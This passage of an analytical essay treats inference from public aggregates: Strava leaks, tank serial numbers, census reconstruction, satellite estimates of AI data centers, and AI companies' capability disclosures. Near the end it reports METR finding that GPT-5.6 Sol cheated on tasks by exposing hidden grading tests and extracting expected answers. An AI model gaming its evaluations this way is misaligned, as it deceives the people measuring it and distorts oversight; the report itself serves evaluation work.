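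A sailor's run and a satellite photograph together revealed the position of a French aircraft carrier. On 13 March the sailor recorded a 35-minute run at sea north-west of Cyprus. Gizmodo's *Strava’s Fitness App Exposed the Real-Time Location of a French Aircraft Carrier* notes that he could have been on the carrier or on one of its escorts. *Le Monde* then found the carrier close by on a satellite photograph, according to Watson's *Un marin français fait fuiter une position stratégique sur Strava* (2026). France had already announced that the ship was in the eastern Mediterranean but meant to keep its coordinates secret. In *StravaLeaks*, a question to the defense minister in April, the Socialist deputy Guedj accepted that the ship's presence there was known and objected to the release of its exact position.

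According to iDNES.cz's *Bezpečnostní riziko. Francouzští vojáci sdílí svůj „utajovaný“ pohyb přes fitness aplikaci*, the newspaper eventually compiled a list of almost 18,600 fitness-app accounts that had been active at about a hundred French bases. After a year of monitoring and several front-page stories, only about 7 percent of the users had made their profiles private. The French army then banned staff on foreign missions from publishing workouts with locations. In Britain, reporters counted nearly 520 people who had shared routes at military sites, including 110 at the Faslane submarine base. Layton adds that they traced one of these people to the submarine he worked on.

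These leaks may have led to deaths, though nobody has shown it. Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*, reports a Sky News finding that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at American military sites in the Middle East, many of which Iran later attacked. At one air base in Jordan, soldiers stopped posting runs in March and resumed in April, mostly around the barracks. In July an attack on the base's housing killed three soldiers. But Iran could have found the barracks on satellite images, and companies also sell location data from ordinary phone apps. Dawn's *Pentagon says US military personnel reportedly being targeted using location data* reports that in 2016 an American contractor used such data to follow special forces from their home bases to a staging post in Syria.

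Most of the later cases involved individual public profiles rather than totals. Strava's heat map is the better warning for a government that wants to publish aggregates, because Strava had taken the obvious precautions of removing names and aggregating the data.

### Serial numbers on German tanks

In the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated Germany's tank production from a handful of captured vehicles. German manufacturers numbered gearboxes and other parts in sequence, which helped mechanics and revealed nothing about any one tank. In early 1943, economists at the American embassy in London began to collect these numbers.

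Suppose the Allies have captured four tanks numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60, and the factory numbers its tanks consecutively from 1. The factory must have built at least 60 tanks, and probably more, because four random captures are unlikely to include the last one built. The Allies want to estimate how many more.

The Allies haven't seen 56 of the numbers below 60. Those numbers fall into four gaps, with an average length of 14: 18 below 19, 20 between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. If the captures are random, the gap above the highest number seen should be about as long as the others on average, so the best estimate is 60 + 14 = 74.

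With k captured tanks and a highest number of m, the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. Adding it to m gives the estimate

N = m + m/k − 1.

An estimate from only four tanks is very uncertain. If there were 125 tanks, four randomly captured tanks would all have numbers of 60 or lower about one time in twenty, so the Allies couldn't rule out 120. Forty captured tanks with the same highest number would lower the estimate to 60.5 and make it much less uncertain. The formula assumes that every tank was equally likely to be captured. If the newest tanks hadn't reached the front, the estimate would be too low.

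After the war the Allies could compare their monthly estimates with German records:

| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high for the first month, 10 percent too low for the second and 4 percent too low for the third. Conventional intelligence estimates were too high by a factor of four to eight. The economists made the serial-number estimates well after those months, so they had more captured equipment to study than an analyst in 1940 would have had.

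Before the Normandy landings, the Allies used a variant of the method on two captured Panther tanks. They examined the tanks' 64 road wheels for marks left by the molds and estimated how many molds the factories were using. British wheel makers told them how many wheels a mold could produce in a month. From this they estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, close to the German figure of 276.

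Atomic officials warned in 1959 that enough trivial shipping records would add up to a secret total. Serial numbers are a greater risk because an outsider can estimate the total from only a sample. A factory can prevent this by assigning numbers at random and keeping a private list of which vehicle is which, and this doesn't hinder its mechanics. But someone has to realize that the numbers matter. In the 1980s, Israel classified its production of Merkava tanks but let Americans visit the production line, where they could read the serial numbers.

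### A share price and the hydrogen bomb

The tank estimates revealed the scale of production. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, used public data to infer a secret technique.

Some of Alchian's colleagues at RAND knew which metal was essential to the new hydrogen bomb, and they properly refused to tell the economists. Alchian looked up which companies produced the candidates, such as lithium, beryllium and thorium, and followed their share prices. Shares in one of them, the Lithium Corporation of America, had risen sharply. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks," and two days later, as he remembered it, RAND told him to withdraw it.

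He was right. The first American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium and needed a refrigeration plant far too large for an aircraft. Lithium deuteride is solid and needs no refrigeration. The United States first tested a bomb that used it on 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo explosion at Bikini Atoll.

Share prices respond to a secret program because the program has to buy things. A large government order raises the supplier's expected profits, and people who learn of the order, or guess at it, buy shares without needing to know any physics. The price alone can't identify the material, since shares rise for many reasons. Alchian started with a short list of candidate materials that any competent physicist could have written, and used share prices to choose among them.

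In 2014 the economist Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis with the old price records. He found that Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48 percent in the three weeks after Castle Bravo, ended the month up 28 percent, and returned 461 percent over the year. The other companies on the list and the wider market did much worse.

This supports Alchian's choice of metal better than his story. He remembered the price rising from two or three dollars in August to about thirteen in December, before the test. Newhard's clearest evidence comes from after the test, when traders could also read newspaper speculation about what had exploded. The rise Alchian remembered is close in size to the one Newhard found for the whole year, so he may have misremembered only the dates. If so, the price partly reflected public guesses. With perhaps half a dozen candidates, Alchian could also have picked the right metal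 by luck, though the size of the rise makes that unlikely.

The memorandum would have taught Soviet designers little, because they had used lithium deuteride in their own test in August 1953. A country that had not yet chosen a fuel would have learned more, just as it would from learning which uranium separation methods had worked. The Atomic Energy Commission could guard its documents and staff, but it could not control what investors concluded about one of its suppliers. It could have disguised its purchases by using several intermediaries or buying some beryllium as a decoy.

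### Rebuilding a table from its totals

Alchian and the tank analysts each needed some luck or skill. Some census experts worry about a method that needs neither. With enough published totals about the same records, it is possible to work out the records by arithmetic.

Suppose a government has six air, naval and army bases, three of which store nuclear warheads. It keeps those three secret but publishes everything else about the bases:

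| Base | Region | Service | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | Air force | Old |
| B | North | Navy | New |
| C | North | Army | New |
| D | South | Air force | New |
| E | South | Navy | Old |
| F | South | Army | New |

The government then publishes how many bases in each group store warheads. Two are in the north and one is in the south. The air force, the navy and the army have one each. One is old and two are new. Every total is above zero and below the number of bases in its group, so no single total reveals whether a particular base stores warheads.

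The totals by service mean that exactly one of A and D stores warheads, and likewise one of B and E and one of C and F. Two of the three northern bases, A, B and C, store them, so one is empty. If A were empty, B would store warheads and E would not, so neither of the old bases, A and E, would have any. If B were empty, both old bases would have some. The published totals show that exactly one old base stores warheads, so C must be empty, and the warheads are at A, B and F.

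Before publication, each of the six bases might or might not have stored warheads, which gave 64 possibilities. Any two of the three sets of totals leave at least three possibilities, but all three together leave only one. An official who checked each set for safety separately would have approved all three.

Rounding totals slightly may not protect the data behind them. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database of n people, each with a secret yes or no, and an outsider who can ask how many people in any group have a yes. They proved that if the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of n, the outsider can rebuild almost the whole database in a reasonable amount of computing time. For a million people the square root is 1,000, so errors of 50 would not be enough to protect the data.

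The square root enters because errors cancel in random groups. Suppose a guessed database covers a million people and is wrong about 100,000 of them. In a random group of half the population, some wrong guesses add one to the total and others subtract one, so they mostly cancel, typically leaving an error of about 150. If the official answers are accurate to within 50, a few questions will usually contradict the guess. After enough questions, the only guesses left are right about nearly everyone. Officials can prevent this by giving less accurate answers or answering fewer questions. The theorem allows for a great many questions, so it is not evidence against publishing one total a year.

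### The 2010 census

In 2010, the US Census Bureau asked everyone six basic questions, including age, sex, race and relationship to the householder. It published at least 7.7 billion figures based on the answers for about 309 million people, or around 25 figures per person. Many covered a single census block, which is often one city block with a few dozen residents. The law forbids the Bureau to reveal anyone's answers, so it swapped some households between neighborhoods in the data before making the tables.

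The Bureau's researchers later tried to reconstruct individual records from the published tables. They treated the tables as a huge set of equations and used computers to find a list of people, each with a block, age, sex, race and ethnicity, that fitted them. About 46 percent of the reconstructed records matched a real person's confidential record exactly, and 71 percent matched if the age could be off by a year. The researchers then compared the list with commercial databases of names and addresses and correctly named about 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population.

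Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, two population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected in 2022 that the Bureau had no control group, because a made-up 40-year-old woman will often match someone on a block with enough residents. They generated ages and sexes at random, gave each invented person the block's most common race and ethnicity, and matched a real person about 41 percent of the time. On this measure, the Bureau's computers did only slightly better than guessing.

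Their criticism of the 46 percent figure is sound, but it does not show that the reconstruction failed, because matching ordinary residents by luck is little evidence of how well it worked on unusual ones. In 2023 the Bureau's researchers published a stricter analysis. They found that in 70 percent of blocks, with 97 million residents, the tables allowed only one possible list of people, with ages grouped as in the tables, so an outsider could know the list was right without seeing the confidential records. Those blocks included 3.4 million people who were unique on their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. The researchers inferred the race or ethnicity of these people correctly 95 percent of the time, while Ruggles and Van Riper's rule would be wrong about all of them.

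An outsider still has to match a reconstructed record with a name from another source, and a person's neighbors may already know his race. How much harm the tables did is therefore open to argument, but it is much harder to dispute that they revealed individual records in most blocks.

### Measured noise

For the 2020 census the Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy, which Nissim, Cynthia Dwork and two colleagues introduced in 2006. The method adds enough random noise to a true total before release that the published figure would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing.

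A number called epsilon (ε) sets how strong the promise is. Any result may be at most e^ε times as likely with a given record as without it. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7, and a simple count can be published with noise that keeps it within 3 of the truth 95 percent of the time. With ε = 0.1, the factor is only 1.1, but that margin grows to 30. The promise weakens with each release, because an outsider could average away the noise, so the epsilons of all the releases add up. Ten counts at 0.1 each total 1. An agency can set a limit on the total and stop publishing when it reaches that limit.

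After data users complained that test versions distorted the figures for small places, the Bureau raised its limit, ε, to about 17 for the 2020 tables about people that states use to draw voting districts. At that value, the formal factor is nearly 28 million, which guarantees very little. The Bureau's researchers argue that the actual protection is much stronger than this worst case, and their tests support them. Critics can reasonably reply that the Bureau adopted the method for its mathematical guarantee.

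Differential privacy suits a census because removing one person barely changes a nation's totals. It is less useful for a secret program with a few large parts. An error of only a few warheads in the US stockpile figure would hide whether any one warhead existed, but officials don't worry about one warhead. Hiding a group of 200 equally well, such as all the warheads of one type, would take 200 times as much noise. With ε = 1, the official figure could then be off by 600, far more than the error in private analysts' estimates.

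### Few totals and many

The governments that published warhead counts and intelligence budgets released so few figures that the secret details could not be reconstructed from them. The intelligence budget adds four figures a year, which cover hundreds of programs. By contrast, the census published 25 figures per person, and the heat map published one for every few meters of road. A first step in judging whether a set of totals is dangerous is to compare the number of totals with the number of secret items they cover.

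Fine detail also removes the protection that comes from combining many activities into one total. Strava's worldwide total of a billion activities was harmless, and so was the total for London, but totals that covered a single base or soldier caused harm. Governments face the same problem when they break figures down by agency, site or year.

In these accidents, nobody was responsible for checking what the data revealed in combination. Strava removed names, German engineers numbered gearboxes, and the Census Bureau examined its tables, but none of them tested what an expert could work out from everything together. Deliberate releases usually get more scrutiny, though the Smyth Report's reviewers still missed what readers could learn by comparing its editions.

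Even a careful reviewer can do little about the mosaic effect when other companies hold the data. The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* (2026) reports that the movements of more than 30 service members leaked through Polarsteps, a travel app whose internal systems gave out more data than users could see. No military reviewer could have found the leak by reading the app's public pages.

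## What outsiders can measure of an AI program

A government that built a large AI project would reveal much of it through the construction alone. The computers need enormous buildings, as much electricity as a city, and outdoor cooling equipment. Builders must report some of this to regulators, and commercial satellites can photograph much of the rest.

A state deciding what to publish needs to know how much of this outsiders can already work out, and how accurately. A rival learns little from an official figure if outside estimates are as close as they were for the warhead total.

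The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. By the end of November 2026 it had published estimates for 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

### Cooling fans, turbines and permits

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts tell an AI data center from a warehouse in a satellite image. They look for cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Then they count the cooling units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove, and the analysts calculate

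IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. The whole facility's power is about 1.2 times IT power for companies like Google and Amazon, and about 1.4 times for most others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

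Few estimates are that good. Epoch says that 80 percent of its IT power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Where Epoch had another figure to compare, its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, but the analysts had adjusted the model using the same cases, so it may do worse on new ones. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW. They knew that was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a smaller error. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

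Permits help where images are unclear. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, the number of planned buildings and the owner. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than peak demand. Permits also describe plans, which change, and some local governments don't put permits online. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

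Grid filings can mislead anyone who relies on them alone. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI began building in 2025, had no utility power, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. The local utility was still studying whether to supply it with between 260 MW and 1.1 GW. The site ran on gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Satellite images showed about 59 of them in May 2026, with a capacity of roughly 1.3 GW. In March, Mississippi regulators had issued a permit for 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW. That was close to the capacity already on the site, but xAI had not yet installed any of the permitted generators.

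### Checking the estimate for Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a history of the xAI data center that can be compared with its owner's disclosures. For several months, including September 2026, Epoch's estimate was 946 MW of IT power. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *S-1/A*, a document for investors, reported a first group of about 110,000 Nvidia chips using 210 MW, a second group of 110,000 using 220 MW, and a planned expansion of at least 220,000 chips and more than 400 MW.

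Those figures add up to 830 MW. Epoch interprets them as the power of the servers alone, and it usually multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for networking and other equipment, which here gives 946 MW. The famous estimate is therefore SpaceX's own disclosure with a correction applied, so its agreement with SpaceX is not evidence that analysts can measure a site from space.

The independent evidence comes from the physical equipment. Epoch calculated that by June 2026 the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, 10 and 5 percent below the disclosed figure. An earlier comparison is more impressive because the estimates came months before the disclosure. In September 2025, Epoch counted 121 chillers at the site, enough for 200 MW. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its data center estimates, also put the cooling at about 200 MW and estimated that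 it could serve roughly 110,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *SemiAnalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. SpaceX's filing later gave 110,000 chips and 210 MW. The analysts may have had some help from Musk, who often posts about his data centers.

Outsiders also corrected Elon Musk's announcement on 19 January 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), Epoch replied that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. A citizen could likewise correct an official who exaggerated a state project's progress.

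Epoch's forecasts have been less reliable than its measurements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, forecast that the whole Colossus 2 facility would reach 1 GW in February 2026. Multiplying Epoch's later estimates by its factor of 1.4 gives about 690 MW in early April and 1,320 MW in mid-June, so the site passed 1 GW two to four months late.

Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, listed Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, behind a 1,037 MW site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. By the end of the month, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW. The increase of almost a third may have come from new equipment or from a new reading of the evidence.

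For its older neighbor, Colossus 1, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 340 MW and about 230,000 chips, while Anthropic, which rents the site, announced more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. For the first 100,000 chips there, Epoch estimates 139 MW and SpaceX's filing gives about 130 MW.

### Chips, accounts and staff

Outsiders can also start by estimating the supply of AI chips. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Manufacturers seldom publish exact sales, so Epoch worked out the total from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

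Such a total limits how large a secret project could be, but only loosely. Epoch estimates that the sites it has located hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. A secret project with 1 million H100-equivalents would have used less than 7 percent of the January total, so it could easily fit inside that uncertainty. Export records can narrow the search by showing how many chips a country has imported legally, but they don't show which buildings the chips went to or how many others were smuggled in.

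Outsiders can use company accounts to roughly check estimates of construction. SpaceX reported capital spending of $12.7 billion on AI in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Epoch assumes that an AI data center costs $38 billion per GW of IT power, so the total of $20.4 billion would pay for about 540 MW. Epoch's histories of the two Colossus sites suggest that the company added between 550 and 690 MW over the same period, depending on when the spending on Colossus 1's early-2025 expansion is counted. The match is partly luck, because accounts may leave out leased chips and they include advance payments for equipment that hasn't arrived.

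A government project would not file accounts with a stock market regulator, but its suppliers might. An unexplained jump in a chip company's government sales would attract outsiders' attention, as the price of Lithium Corporation shares did in 1954.

Hiring is the weakest of these signals for measuring a program's size. Job advertisements can reveal a location, a security requirement or a need for engineers who know a particular cooling system. They reveal little about compute, because an owner can double the number of chips without doubling the staff.

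### From megawatts to training compute

A total in megawatts is of limited interest to a citizen or a rival who wants to know how much calculation went into a model. To get from one to the other, an outsider can calculate

training compute = (IT power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second × utilization × seconds.

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the servers and networks around it. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100 percent partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. This is different from the share of its electrical capacity that a site uses, which Epoch says typically averages 60 to 80 percent.

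This table applies the formula to Colossus 2 at 946 MW, assuming that the whole site works on one model:

| Factor | Low | High | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 1,324 MW | Epoch's factor of 1.4 in each direction |
| Power per chip | 2,300 W | 2,050 W | SpaceX's figures, times 1.14 |
| Operations per second per chip | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 | 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic |
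| Utilization | 25% | 50% | Assumption |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 120 days | Assumption |

The low column uses the higher power per chip because fewer chips can then run on the same supply. The number of operations depends on how precisely the chips calculate. Epoch believes most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers. A chip can do about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

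With the low values, 676 MW powers about 294,000 chips, which could perform 7.3 × 10^20 operations a second at full speed. Running at a quarter of that speed for 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds, they would perform about 1 × 10^27 FLOP. With the high values, 646,000 chips running at half speed for 120 days would perform about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

The high result is about 18 times the low one. The factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes in the same direction, and if their errors are unrelated, a more reasonable range is 2 × 10^27 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP. That is still too wide to settle many arguments, such as whether a rule for models above 5 × 10^27 FLOP would cover this one.

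Better photographs would not help much, because uncertainty about power accounts for only a factor of two in the 18-fold extreme range for a run's compute. The remaining factor of nine comes from what happens inside the building, so the range would still be 9-fold if the owner of Colossus 2 published its exact IT power. Power and compute both look like simple facts about scale, but an official figure for a run's compute would remove all of the uncertainty, so publishing it would reveal much more than publishing the power.

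The table also assumes that the outsider knows which chips the site uses. SpaceX disclosed this, but elsewhere Epoch usually infers it from the owner and the opening date, using separate estimates of which company bought which chips. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of its revisions, shows the risk. On 6 November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had changed its mind about the chips inside. Its power estimate for the site barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

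A data center's compute can depend as much on the type of chip as on the size of the building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about a site in Inner Mongolia, estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW. Colossus 2, which uses newer American chips, gets about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt. A foreign observer who knew only the power of a state project's data center could therefore badly misjudge its compute.

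### What the signals leave out

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the whole site trains one model. A data center can train several models at once, run small experiments, or use existing models to answer questions from millions of customers. Epoch lists three users of Colossus 2 (SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor) but doesn't say how they divide it. If one training run used a tenth of the site, the low estimate would fall to about 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the high estimate would be more than 170 times larger.

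Outsiders can miss even a complete change of user. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. When Epoch's analysts looked at the site again on 15 June, they noted no major changes since February except some solar panels next door. They knew about the new tenant only because Anthropic had announced it. At other sites they have to guess, and their database marks some owners as "speculative."

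For these reasons, outsiders usually cannot estimate the compute used to train a particular model unless its developer helps them. SpaceX disclosed in its filing that Colossus 2 was training a model called Grok-5, but not how many chips the run used or for how long. There seems to be no outside estimate of the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, meaning those whose developers don't release the weights. The calculation above gives at best an upper limit on the compute Colossus 2 could have contributed to one of these models.

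None of the signals shows what a model can do, so the public depends mostly on the tests that developers and outside evaluators publish. Satellite images also don't reveal how a model was trained. If a company found a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, its data center would look the same from above, though its next one might be smaller.

### Whether a state could hide a large project

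Epoch's success is only limited evidence that outsiders could find secret projects, because its analysts usually begin with a news story, company announcement, permit or social media post. They have sometimes found sites with less help. After *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, spotted freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Even then, they needed to know the county. Nobody has shown that a public group could find an unannounced data center by searching a whole country, especially where the government forbids the press to mention it.

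A government could put its project on military land, where it might not have to publish permits and could control who came near, but it could not easily hide the heat. A site the size of Colossus 2 can draw more electricity than San Diego uses on average (about 800 MW), and the computers turn almost all of it into heat. Moving the chips underground would hide them, but the cooling equipment would still have to release the heat somewhere. The builders could put the site beside a power station or a steelworks, which already has cooling towers and heavy power lines. An analyst might then see that something large was there without knowing what it was.

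Chinese data centers give some idea of how much analysts can learn from images when other documents are scarce. At Horinger, Epoch's analysts saw water vapor above the cooling towers, blurred colors where the fans were turning, and cars parked outside, and concluded that buildings were operating. They could also see that one of the site's three zones lacked the cooling that AI chips need. But to estimate how full the buildings were, they relied on a report that about 76 percent of the racks in the area were in use.

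Foreign intelligence agencies have spies, intercepted messages and better satellites, so a single gigawatt site would probably not stay hidden from a determined rival for long. Voters have none of these, and their government could refuse to say what the buildings were for. Keeping a very large site's existence secret would therefore work better against citizens than against the rivals it was meant to deceive. The same was largely true of secrecy about the NRO's satellites before 1978.

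A project split among many sites would be harder to find. Epoch AI generally includes sites that will reach about 100 MW, and it acknowledges that smaller ones are harder to detect and could together hold a lot of compute. Ten sites of 95 MW would match the power capacity of Colossus 2. At Colossus 2's efficiency, each would hold about 110,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 had 100,000 when it became the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a site small enough to be missed in 2026 could match the largest from two years earlier.

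Spreading chips across distant sites slows the training of a single model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the connections between sites are slow. Small experiments, or copies of a finished model that work separately, slow down much less. A state could therefore hide its everyday research among many small sites more easily than it could hide a single enormous training run, but it would still have to buy 440,000 chips from very few possible suppliers.

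Renting an entire commercial data center may be the best way for a government to hide an AI program. The government would not need to clear land, apply for permits or build a power plant, and Colossus 1 shows that an observer might see no change. The main risk to secrecy would be that the company's managers, and probably many of its staff, would know that a customer had taken the whole building.

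Reusing an old building also gives observers less time to notice the work. Horinger's first building began operating about 20 months after workers started clearing land. SpaceX says it brought the first chips at Colossus 1, in an abandoned factory, online in 122 days and those at Colossus 2 in 91 days. Commercial satellites may photograph a site often enough to catch work on that scale, but analysts have to look at the right warehouse.

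Governments that agreed to limit AI projects would need to detect cheating, and satellite images could help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes some gaps in the current methods, since SemiAnalysis sells its model privately and Epoch publishes its method without explaining in detail how to analyze an image. An inspector who accused a government of hiding a data center would need a procedure that the government's experts could repeat.

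Inspectors could count the chips at the sites a government declared, but they would not learn whether other sites existed. To check for those, they could compare their count with the number of chips the country had bought or made. Estimates of that number are now so uncertain that a gap of a million H100-equivalents would not prove that a secret site existed. The comparison would be much more useful if chip makers gave inspectors exact sales records, though it would still miss smuggled chips. Inspectors would also want protected ways for engineers and builders to report a secret site.

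People can reveal a secret project even by saying nothing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and a short report appeared in an American journal. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov searched foreign journals in a university library at Voronezh for responses. He found none, and almost nothing on fission at all. The American and British scientists who had published so much on the subject in 1939 had stopped. He concluded that their governments had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet effort to build one.

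Flerov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, and by 1942 their government was working on a bomb. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research that September, but it is uncertain how much his letter influenced the decision, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the bomb in 1941. Flerov could infer that the American project existed, but not how large it was.

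His method worked because physicists had published freely and then stopped. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a state project that published no research would attract less notice today. People might be more likely to notice if several well-known researchers stopped publishing and attending conferences. A government can create the same kind of signal when it stops publishing a figure, as the United States did with its warhead total in 2019.

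## Capability levels and test results that AI companies publish

Most test results showing what AI models can do come from the companies that built them. Their publications are the closest existing evidence of what a state AGI project could publish, but that evidence is imperfect. Good scores attract customers and investors, so a company may publish a figure even if doing so helps rivals a little.

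### Thresholds reached and not reached

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, defines a Critical capability threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was at this level. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold, the first time it had said so of any of its models. It reported that Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer, and had taken full control of a hardened operating system by combining several flaws. OpenAI did not describe the flaws. A rival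 learned that an AI system can do such things, but not how Astra did them or how OpenAI trained it.

The declaration also gave the public a way to check OpenAI's conduct, because the company had committed to stronger safeguards for a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes some of the consequences, including safety checks that might mistakenly block legitimate work.

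Anthropic more often reports that a model has not reached a threshold. Its scale for chemical and biological weapons has two levels, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model that fell short of CB-2. It had judged Claude Mythos 5 the same way in June, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Reporting only that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 would have hidden that Anthropic was less confident than before.

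A company can also move the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' tracker of company terms and policies, records that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout a novel weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main worry but objects to looking only at that route. A model could conceivably meet the old definition but not the new one, so a run of "not reached" verdicts is comparable only if the definition stays the same. Outsiders could see this change, but they would not see a change to the classified threshold in President Trump's June order.

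Outsiders can also ask whether the published evidence supports a company's conclusion. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's finding that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2. The reviewers noted that the finding depended on labor-intensive evaluations and that the newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May.

### What a score leaves out

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that the test was too easy to measure the model's limit. It may also mean that the model's training data contained the answers, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI shared this concern, so it built a private test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two unreported flaws.

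METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the 50 percent time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success on the curve is 50 percent.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three answers, because the model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another it dug out source code containing the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts:

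| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every six months, that is more than two years of progress. Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

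METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours, a wide interval would have been readers' only sign of the problem. Such intervals are common even without much cheating. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. For the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least" 16 hours, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes, because it had run out of hard enough tasks.

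METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the report on Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions as a result, and asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
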